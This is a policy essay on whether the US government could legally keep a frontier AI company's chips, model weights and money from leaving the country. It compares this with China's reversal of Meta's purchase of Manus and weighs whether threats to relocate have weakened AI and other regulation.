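Redwood Research argues that the president could use export rules to keep a frontier company's chips in the country, and an emergency-powers law to block the transfer of its money and model weights. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. The company couldn't move its hardware out secretly, because smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand and a frontier developer would need to move millions. If it abandoned its American assets and started again abroad, it would fall behind its rivals.

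### The legal powers

The table lists model weights under export rules because the government applied those rules to Anthropic's models in June 2026. It also includes the review of foreign takeovers, a power the post does not cover.

| What would move | US power | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export Administration Regulations | A rule or letter based on national security or foreign policy |
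| Model weights | The same regulations | The same, and a legal basis for treating the weights as a controlled item |
| Money, leases and shares | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property |
| The whole company, through a sale | Review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | A foreign buyer who would gain control, and a security risk |
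| Staff | No general power over citizens | – |

The government has its strongest legal position over chips. The regulations define an export as sending or taking an item out of the country, so a company that ships its own servers to its own building in London is an exporter. Whether it needs a licence depends on the destination. In 2025 exporters generally needed none to send the best chips to close allies such as Britain, so that year's rules would not have stopped a move there. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement overnight with a letter to one company, as it did to Nvidia over the H20.

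A company is unlikely to overturn such a letter in court. The usual review is not available, so it could argue only that the department violated the constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, and such arguments seldom succeed. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on a subsidiary of Esquel, a textile group that the department had linked to forced labour in Xinjiang.

Model weights are easier to move, since a complete set fits on a few portable drives, and the law on them is less settled. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the only time the US government has applied export controls to a named company's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Fable and Mythos, and calls the step unprecedented. While the order was in force, Anthropic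 could not have copied either model to a server in London without a licence.

Lawyers doubted some of the order's reach. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order raised the question of whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system. These doubts are mostly about restricting customers' access. Copying weights to a foreign server is much closer to an ordinary export, so a ban on moving weights would be easier to defend than the June order.

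The company could also argue that weights are speech. In cases about encryption software, American appeals courts held in 1999 and 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, although the first court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The judges reasoned partly that programmers read code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights that way, so the argument is weaker for weights, and no court has ruled on it.

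Redwood Research's analysis relies on the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to keep both the money and the weights from leaving. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad, he can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. The president has used the law to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so a bank's lawyers would probably stop the company's transfers before prosecutors got involved.

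The foreign-interest requirement would be easy to meet, since a company moving abroad would almost certainly need a foreign landlord, bank or supplier. The foreign threat is harder to identify when an American company is leaving over a dispute with its own government. Officials would say the threat is foreign spies, who could steal the weights more easily overseas. Judges have almost always deferred to presidents on this point, and Redwood Research expects them to do so again.

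The exemptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) are a bigger obstacle. The act does not let the president block "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this to suspend Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024. A departing developer would argue that its model weights are information too. The exemption does not protect material that export rules control for national security, so the government would do better to put the weights under export control first and use IEEPA only to restrict the money.

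The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs has limited bearing on asset freezes. Redwood Research notes in a footnote that tariffs are taxes, while an asset freeze is a prohibition. The distinction is sound, because the constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Act was written to let presidents block property. Still, presidents have used the Act mostly against foreign governments, companies and individuals, and freezing a large American company's assets because it tried to move would be new.

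The Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of government departments that examines takeovers for security risks, would review a sale of the company to a foreign buyer. The president can forbid a sale on its advice, and courts can review the procedure but not the president's decision. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

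The government has least control over staff. The Supreme Court has treated travel abroad as a protected freedom since 1958, and an American engineer with no criminal case pending can leave. Since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. That rule rests on concerns about weapons and military uses, so extending it to Americans working at a laboratory in London would stretch it a long way. Redwood Research thinks what departing staff remember would not be enough to compete. Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI came within about three months of the best closed models, but with Chinese capital and several years of work.

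Delay would also help the government in court. When the Pentagon cut Anthropic off from its customers, a judge could protect the company by suspending the order and leaving things as they were. But suspending a ban on leaving would let the weights go abroad, and the judge could not bring them back if the government later won. Few judges would do that early in a case, and a company can't sign a lease on a new campus while it waits for a final ruling.

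### Whether a government would use them

Redwood Research likens a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, announcing a move to Canada. It expects front-page coverage, fear that others would follow, and pressure on the president to act. The government would have reasons to act beyond embarrassment, because the US military uses frontier models, American regulators would lose access to the company's safety records, and a foreign government, even a friendly one, might use the models in ways Washington opposes.

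Redwood Research expects the US government to block a frontier company from moving to an allied country, perhaps by prosecuting a few executives instead of confronting the ally. The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad, but Redwood thinks a company leaving is different, because chip sales keep the profits and jobs in the United States and the government can stop the sales later. President Trump's threat in November 2026 to tax American data centres abroad supports this forecast, since building in Finland is a much smaller step than leaving. No frontier developer has tried to leave, so the forecast is untested.

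Stopping a company from leaving is also legally easier than taking it over. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. According to Redwood Research, the parts of the Defense Production Act that might once have allowed such a seizure have expired. A government can get much of what it would want from ownership by refusing a licence, at no cost to its budget.

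### What a company would leave behind

Even with the government's approval, a departing company would need somewhere to train its next model. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht made this point in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* in March 2026, a week after Hegseth's ban, when some Europeans were suggesting that Anthropic might move to Europe. He calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one 2.2-gigawatt American campus, while EuroHPC, the European Union's public supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000 accelerators in all.

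That is a ratio of more than 17 to 1. A Trainium2 performs about 1.3 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, though, and an Nvidia H100 about 2 quadrillion. Many European accelerators are slower than an H100, but even if all of them matched it, the campus would have about eleven times as much computing power.

Public supercomputers are a small part of Europe's computing capacity, but even with private sites included, Europe appears to have less than Amazon's Indiana cluster alone. Its planned sites were late as well. Leicht notes that a one-gigawatt French project was still at the memorandum stage, and that the EU did not expect its "AI gigafactories" to operate before 2028.

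Leicht also argues that Anthropic had a financial reason to stay. It wanted to list before OpenAI, and moving abroad would have meant starting again with new underwriters and a smaller stock exchange. Anthropic did list first, in November, so Leicht read its incentives correctly. But that race is now over, and a company with a foreign legal seat can still be listed in the United States, as Alibaba is.

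Other financial ties remain, such as Anthropic's future leases. A 2004 law taxes a company that moves its legal seat abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it, so moving only the legal seat would save little tax.

Redwood Research claims that a company would fall behind if it abandoned its American assets, but how long it stayed behind would depend on whether it could still buy new chips. Suppose its rivals' computing power grows 2.5 times a year, from 100 units to 250 and then 625. A company that leaves its own 100 units behind, but can buy the same new chips as its rivals, has 150 units after one year and 525 after two, or 84% of what they have. Losing the old chips would hurt badly for a year and then matter less and less, because they would make up a shrinking share of the total.

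The company would suffer far more if it could not buy new chips. TSMC's factories use American equipment, and the United States claims control over chips made with it. In 2020 the Commerce Department used this power to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology group. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the following year, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. If Washington applied the same rule to a developer that had moved to London, the 150 units would fall to zero.

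Huawei survived with the help of a large home market, a government determined to support it, and chip factories in China that could replace some of what it had lost. A developer in London would have none of these on a comparable scale.

### Gradual expansion and the rule that would have capped it

Leicht doesn't conclude that American allies should give up. He wants a "sizeable minority" of American developers' computing power and business to be in allied democracies, and suggests how governments could attract it:

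- long-term government contracts, including for security work, of the kind Anthropic had just lost
- investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds
- copyright and data rules as liberal as America's for training models
- fast approval for data centres and for power plants on site
- competitive corporate tax
- early access to chip-making equipment and other supplies that allies control.

Leicht expects this to give host countries some leverage. If a group of allies switched off 10% of the world's capacity for answering users' requests, prices would jump everywhere, much as small oil producers can move the oil price. A host could also insist that a developer honour its contracts or lose the use of a data centre on the host's territory.

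For the company, that leverage is another political risk. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of being closed by local politics in a given year, independently of the others. A company with one site has a 5% chance of losing everything. With two equal sites in different countries, it has a 0.25% chance of losing both in the same year, but almost a 10% chance of losing at least one. This is a good trade for a company that can move its work between sites.

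Foreign offices protect a developer well against visa rules, but spreading out does nothing against an export order that applies to the whole company. An American developer's data centre in Norway still belongs to an American company, holds chips that American export law covers, and runs weights that the company exported from California. The June order applied worldwide. Because it barred foreign nationals, it affected staff abroad more than staff in San Francisco. If a developer had followed Leicht's advice and hired mainly in London, more of its researchers would have lost access.

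Redwood Research expects even a slow move of staff and data centres to provoke a backlash. Leicht partly agrees and recommends that allies present the plan as investment in American companies, keep Washington informed and let it set limits on what technology may move. A company that expands on those terms remains subject to American law, but a future departure becomes more realistic because with each foreign site it would have less to abandon.

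The Biden administration tried to limit how much AI computing power American companies could place abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule on the spread of AI that capped chip exports to most countries. Large cloud companies could obtain a special status that spared them from applying for each shipment. An American company with that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and 18 close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

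Redwood Research describes the rule as requiring companies to keep half their compute at home. Strictly, this was a condition of the special status, but the description is right in effect because a company building on several continents would have struggled without that status.

The cap would have restricted gradual expansion abroad very little at first. A company with 80 units at home and 20 abroad, whose total then grew to 250, could have put 105 of the 150 new units abroad and still had half its total at home. After that, it could have built abroad only as fast as it built in America. The rule would have prevented a complete exit but left plenty of room for what Leicht proposes.

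The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The rule was strict, but its definitions and percentages were public and companies had four months to prepare. Under the old rule, a company planning a data centre in Finland in late 2026 would have known exactly how large the centre could be, whereas under the threatened tax it could not work out whether the project would be profitable.

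### Britain's approach to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave allied governments an early chance to try something like Leicht's plan. In March 2026 Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Dario Amodei inviting the company to move there and offering a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Officials at Britain's technology department then drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock listing in London. The prime minister's office supported the plan, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, and officials meant to present it to Amodei in late May.

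Unlike Khan's letter, the officials' reported proposals did not ask Anthropic to move. The company already had about 200 employees in Britain, about 60 of them researchers, and had hired the former prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser. National Technology's *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* quotes a person familiar with the plan who called a dual listing "the dream" but unlikely. The business secretary, Peter Kyle, said the effort was about talent, not a listing.

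Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, and the data centre it leased in September was in Queensland rather than Britain. While British officials were preparing their offer, it signed an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing power from 2027, which it called its largest such commitment so far. It had announced offices in Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru, Paris and Munich in the autumn of 2025, months before the designation, so more foreign offices in 2026 would be weak evidence that the company was hedging against Washington.

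OpenAI gained Pentagon work from the dispute and had no such reason to hedge, but it also committed to expanding in London and making the city its largest research centre outside the United States. British talent and customers would have attracted Anthropic even without any designation.

Leicht had warned against public offers of this kind. In his view, Washington knew that Anthropic couldn't leave, so an offer gave the company no bargaining power and would only help officials portray it as disloyal. That argument is strongest against an invitation to relocate, such as Khan's. Opening a larger office is an ordinary business decision for an American company, and Kyle's emphasis on talent suggests that British ministers understood the difference.

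Britain has limited power to protect a company from Washington. Piper (2026) writes in *Tech and the special relationship* that the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025, three months after announcing it. President Trump was reportedly annoyed by Britain's 2% tax on digital sales and by slow progress on farm trade. Talks on nuclear technology resumed in February, but those on AI were still frozen when Piper wrote in March. Piper also notes that Britain has no domestic supplier to match the largest American ones, so a government that sheltered one American company would risk losing access to the others.

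### Manus, the Chinese counterpart

China has already stopped an AI company from coming under foreign ownership. In March 2025 a Beijing start-up called Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. Chinese state media hailed it as the next DeepSeek. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its operations in China. In December Meta bought the company for $2 billion.

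China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about the rules on foreign investment and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it.

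On 27 April the commission issued a one-sentence order, without explanation, requiring the parties to undo the sale. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that China had never before used its 2021 rules on foreign-investment security to reverse a completed deal. The law firm says officials probably chose those rules because export controls and data laws would not have let them reverse a change of ownership, and a merger case would have taken longer and required published reasons.

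The order also referred to the Manus "project" rather than a company, which let Beijing ignore that the legal entity was now in Singapore. China's foreign investment law makes security decisions final, so the parties could not challenge the order in court. Singapore did not resist. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) links to its report that the Singaporean government saw no breach of local law and respected other countries' security concerns.

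Beijing did not want a foreign rival to acquire technology that Chinese engineers had developed in China, and state media accused Manus of moving to Singapore to avoid supervision. The United States reviews foreign takeovers for similar reasons and restricts American investment in Chinese AI. The Chinese procedure was harsher because the government gave no reasons, published no decision when it barred the founders from leaving China, and acted four months after the buyer had paid.

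The Manus dispute ended with less damage than seemed likely in April. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported in August that the sale had been cancelled. According to Caixin, earlier shareholders including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, and the founders took charge again on 1 September. On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid.

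Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, cites sources who said that officials had lifted the travel limits on both men and that the overseas headquarters was still in Singapore. Xiao had already travelled between China and Singapore. Manus was recruiting for 17 posts, all in Beijing, and one source said its ownership was now mainly Chinese. Beijing reversed the sale and drew much of the work back to China, but did not force the company to give up its foreign base.

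The government has since made the power it used on the founders into a general rule. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that rules in force since 15 September allow officials to stop citizens from leaving if they engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), officials say the rules respond to growing security risks abroad and do not affect ordinary travel. Founders now at least have a published rule, though "industrial security" is so broad that few could be sure when it applies.

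An American president could freeze a company's accounts and block its exports, but he lacks Beijing's power to keep its founders in the country. In China, the founders were the easiest part of the company to hold, and Beijing gained control of them by inviting them to a meeting.

### What blocking exit costs

When a government stops one company from leaving, it also warns people who have not yet set up there. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing CNBC, reports that Duncan Clark, a consultant who advised Alibaba in its early days, summed up the lesson of the Manus case for founders as "if you start in China, you stay in China". An ambitious founder could respond by staying in China or by starting the company elsewhere.

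The economists Leonardo Bartolini and Allan Drazen made a general version of this argument in 1997. In their model, a government that lets money leave freely signals that it will treat investors well later, which attracts more money, while restricting outflows signals the opposite. The model concerns financial capital in countries that were opening their markets, so it is only a guide to the direction of the effect on AI companies.

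The cost to investors of blocking foreign sales depends on how they expect to be paid. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into a start-up, with a 10% chance that its stake sells to a foreign buyer for $600 million, a 10% chance that the stake is worth $600 million in a domestic listing, and an 80% chance that it is worth nothing. The stake is worth $120 million on average. If the government blocks foreign sales, and half of the start-ups that would have sold abroad find a domestic buyer at $400 million, the average falls to $80 million. That is less than the fund put in, so it would refuse to invest on the old terms.

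Chinese start-ups with foreign backers are in roughly this position. American start-ups are mostly bought by American companies or list in New York, so a ban on foreign takeovers would take little from their investors. Manus's October funding round shows that Chinese investors would still invest in a company that could not sell itself to Meta. The round is poor evidence about foreign investors, because the price reflected a popular product and an AI boom as well as the blocked sale.

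Using IEEPA to block a departure would put foreign investors at more risk than American ones. The law applies to property in which a foreigner has an interest, so GIC and MGX, the Singaporean and Abu Dhabi funds that hold Anthropic shares, have more to fear from a freeze than an American pension fund does. Unless investors trusted the government to use the power narrowly, founders might prefer American money, which would make the industry a little poorer and more dependent on one country.

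Established American companies would notice a ban on leaving least, since few of them want to go and compute already keeps them there. They would still lose bargaining power, because a government has less reason to treat a company well if it knows the company can't leave. They could build their next data centres abroad, but only if officials allowed it.

The people most likely to change their plans are those who have not yet committed to the United States, as with the Chinese doctoral students who stopped coming in years when few of those already there left. A French or Indian founder who chose San Francisco over Paris would gain American capital and chips, but the company could probably never move to the founder's home country. For most founders in 2026, the capital and chips would be worth that restriction. The rest would start their companies abroad, and American statistics would not show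 them as a loss.

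## Threats to leave as a way to stop regulation

The US government can stop a frontier AI company from leaving the country, but California cannot stop one from moving to Texas, and no country can force a company to sell its products there. Since at least 2023, companies and their political allies have argued against new AI rules by pointing out that developers can move or withhold products. No large developer is known to have left a state or country over a safety law, though several have kept products out of Europe for months.

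### When a threat works

A threat to leave should persuade a legislator only if the company would gain by leaving and its departure would harm the state more than dropping the rule would. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a rule that would cost it $10 billion in total. The table is based on the assumptions that moving a headquarters within the United States costs $5 billion, that each market accounts for the same share of the company's value as of its sales, and that leaving the United States would destroy half the company's value.

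| What the company could do | Cost of the rule it escapes | Cost of leaving | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another US state, if the rule covers only companies based in the first | $10 billion | $5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Make the same move, if the rule covers anyone selling in the first state | 0 | $5 billion | −$5 billion |
| Stop selling in a country with 0.5% of its sales | $10 billion | $5 billion | +$5 billion |
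| Stop selling in a market with 15% of its sales | $10 billion | $150 billion | −$140 billion |
| Leave the United States | $10 billion | $500 billion | −$490 billion |

A large economy protects a country from companies' threats to leave. Britain has about 3% of the world economy, so the company would lose about $30 billion by withdrawing, three times what the rule costs.

Legislators have to guess how much a rule is worth, how much the state would lose if a company left, and how likely the company is to leave. If a state values the rule at $1 billion and would lose $4 billion if the company left, it should drop the rule whenever it thinks the threat is more than 25% likely to be real. The company knows its own costs much better than the state does, so it has a reason to make threats it would never carry out.

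The United States would lose far more than any single state if a developer left, but it can refuse to let the developer leave. Redwood Research concludes that threatening to relocate gives companies no bargaining power over the federal government.

### OpenAI and the European Union

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" there if it could not. Altman objected to a draft that might have labelled general models such as GPT-4 "high risk" and so imposed extra safety requirements on their developers (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*).

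Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the rules, replied that they "cannot be bargained" (ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*). Two days after the London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). The EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy, so few people would have believed the threat for long.

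The EU softened the draft. The final law does not treat general-purpose models as high risk by default, and gives their developers a separate, lighter set of duties. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments pressed for lighter rules, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral in Paris. Their lobbying is a better explanation for the change than Altman's threat to leave, which he had withdrawn six months earlier. OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

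### California's two safety bills

Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether a model could cause critical harm and to put safeguards in place, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

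On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The company did not say that it would itself leave. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state (PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). To escape it, a company would have had to leave and give up its Californian customers. California accounts for nearly 4% of the world economy, so the example company would lose almost $40 billion to avoid a rule that would cost it $10 billion.

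Developers also disagreed about the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then in California, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). A bill that two frontier developers could accept seems unlikely to have driven all the others out of the state.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) mentions early on that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the fear of losing them may have influenced the decision. Newsom said he objected because the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, not on how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers the largest developers but mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious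 incidents. A successful threat to leave could explain the lighter law, but so could a sincere objection to SB 1047.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and eleven months later OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the state. xAI is now part of Texas-based SpaceX, but Musk had been moving companies to Texas since 2021 and had backed SB 1047, a stricter bill. SB 53 costs large developers very little because most already published safety plans, so their staying is almost no evidence of how they would respond to a demanding law.

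### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI came closer to a threat of its own in 2025, in a dispute over company law. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, but California's attorney general, who supervises charities, could object because a non-profit controlled OpenAI. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators blocked the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that a $19 billion funding deal was at risk. OpenAI denied any plans to leave (Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025)).

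OpenAI and the California Attorney General settled on 27 October. In the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California and to give 21 days' notice before moving them. It also agreed that its safety committee could halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

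Moving would have helped OpenAI less than the reports implied, because the California attorney general's powers cover charities that hold assets in the state even if they are based elsewhere. The state still wanted a written promise that the headquarters would stay. According to the agreement, OpenAI benefits California by over a billion dollars a year. That is only about 0.02% of the state's economy, but the tax at stake is larger. California taxes gains on shares at up to 13.3%, so if residents sold $50 billion of OpenAI shares, it could collect as much as $6.7 billion. It would lose some of that if the shareholders moved away before selling.

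The promise to stay is weaker than it looks, because the directors' duties under Delaware law override it. California mostly gained a warning period in which it could bargain again.

### Keeping products out of one market

Companies much more often delay a product in a place whose rules they dislike.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 16 weeks |
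| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 22 weeks |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 12 weeks |

Google postponed Bard's EU launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not provided enough information about privacy. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for its delay in releasing AI features there. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, also arrived late in Britain, where EU law no longer applies, so the EU's rules can't be the whole explanation for such delays.

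In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new models that handle images as well as text in the EU, citing the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. A month earlier Ireland's regulator had asked it to pause a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. The EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion on AI training that December, and Meta went ahead with the plan in May 2025. However, the licence for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, still barred companies based in the EU from using the models.

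A threat to delay a product is credible because delay costs the company little. Suppose the example company earns $50 billion a year, 15% of it in the EU, and holds back a product that would bring in a tenth of its European income. A six-month delay costs it $375 million, compared with $150 billion for leaving the market, and it can change its mind at any time. But the threat puts little pressure on legislators unless voters care about the product, because residents lose a useful service for a few months while the state loses no jobs or tax. A regulator worried about the product may also be content to see it arrive late.

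### Crypto companies before 2025

American crypto companies had better reasons to leave than AI developers have had. From 2021 to January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, held that most crypto tokens were securities that issuers had to register. It enforced this view mainly by suing companies. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, asked for written rules in 2022. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court found that it had not adequately explained the refusal.

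The SEC argued that existing law was clear enough and that companies did not want to follow it. The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022, which left customers about $8 billion short, showed how much harm an unregulated company could do.

The main evidence that this drove people away comes from Electric Capital, an investment firm that uses public code to count crypto developers. Its *2024 Developer Report* (2024) finds that the US share of these developers fell from 38% in 2015 to 19% in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Maria Shen, a partner at the firm, blamed regulatory uncertainty for much, but not all, of the decline.

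The fall in share does not mean that American developers left. By Electric Capital's count, the world total grew 39% a year after 2015, or about 19-fold over nine years. At half its earlier share, the United States would still have nearly ten times as many developers. The industry grew faster elsewhere, particularly in India, which added the most new developers in 2024 and has a large and growing software workforce in every field.

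The timing is also ambiguous. Blockworks, a crypto news site, reported from an earlier edition that the US share had fallen by two percentage points a year for five years, to 29% in 2022. Other editions put it at 26% at the end of 2023 and 19% in late 2024. On these figures, the decline would have sped up just as the SEC was suing the largest exchanges, which is what the critics would predict.

But the editions are inconsistent. The one Blockworks used put Asia's share of crypto developers at 13% in 2022, while Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) gives 13% for 2015 and 32% for 2024. Asia is unlikely to have gained 19 points in two years, so the method probably changed. The later figures also cover only developers who stated their location, about 30% of the total. Electric Capital invests in crypto and was campaigning for friendlier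 rules.

Other evidence shows that some people were afraid. Jason Yanowitz, a co-founder of Blockworks, said that about 37% of the speakers at its 2023 conference dropped out to avoid being on American soil (Blockworks' *The US crypto industry is bouncing back after rough regulatory year*). This did not happen in 2024, although the SEC had just warned several more companies that it might sue them.

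Industry groups also cite the amount of business done abroad. Crypto Council for Innovation's *Why Digital Asset Market Structure Legislation Is Needed Now* (2026) reports that 88% of trading in 2025 took place on exchanges based outside the United States, and calls this offshoring. But much of the foreign business was never American. Binance, the largest exchange, began in China in 2017 and left because of a Chinese ban. Tether, the largest issuer of stablecoins (tokens that companies back with dollars or similar assets), moved to El Salvador from the British Virgin Islands, not from the United States as Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Asset Innovators Already Moving Offshore* states.

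After President Trump took office in 2025, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. In July Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins. In December the Jito Foundation, which supports software for the Solana network, said it was bringing its core operations back to the United States. Coinspeaker's *Jito Foundation Says Core Operations Will Return To Us, Credits GENIUS Act* (2025) quotes the foundation's complaint that under the previous SEC every product decision carried "real but unquantifiable legal risk".

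Nobody can yet tell how many others followed. Electric Capital published its last annual report in 2024, and the Crypto Council's 2026 paper still gives the 19% figure from that year as current. Coinbase's chief executive said in 2023 that moving abroad was possible, and the company opened an offshore exchange in Bermuda but remained a US company. In summer 2026, under a government friendly to crypto, Coinbase again suggested that companies might leave if the Senate failed to pass the CLARITY Act, a broader crypto bill.

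AI companies will probably relocate less readily than crypto companies have, because a crypto company can consist of a few dozen programmers working on public code, with no data centre to abandon and no export licence to obtain.

### Evidence from environmental rules

Economists have measured relocation in polluting industries for much longer. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties that miss federal air-quality standards have to impose stricter rules on new factories, so researchers can compare them with counties that meet the standards. Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, found that the stricter rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years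 compared with the others. Some of those jobs moved to other American counties, so the national loss was smaller.

Moves abroad were more modest. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that American multinationals subject to the stricter air rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by 9%. *Asymmetric Industrial Energy Prices and International Trade* (Sato and Dechezleprêtre, 2015) found that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10%, imports rose by only 0.2%.

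These studies measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that companies respond much more to a strict county than to a strict country, which fits the payoff table. A company that moves within the United States keeps the same customers, currency and courts. Relocation should protect an AI company less than it protects a steelmaker, because a factory's output is easier to regulate where it is made than where it is sold, while a legislature can write an AI law to cover everyone who sells in its territory.

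### The argument over capital flight

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must drop AI safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. Part of that belief is the fear that talent and capital will leave. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 advice to the British government that developers choose where to train models partly by "ease of compliance". Tech Nation, a British start-up group, told Parliament that 43% of founders it had surveyed were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

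Abiri responds that regulation explains little about where technology companies grow. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Abiri attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. China, the rival that most worries American officials, also regulates AI, and a security review delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot chatbot by about six months.

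Abiri also argues that good rules can speed companies up. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and set deadlines for reviews. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding. Abiri admits that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

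Some of this evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. Faster drug reviews show that a well-funded regulator is better than a slow one, but they are little evidence of whether regulated companies keep up with unregulated rivals. Abiri also presents a survey about crypto as early evidence about AI rules. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth.

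People who think the threats to leave are credible can argue that the record covers only the rules that were enacted after lobbying. The EU softened its draft AI Act and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody has seen how developers would react to the versions they feared most.

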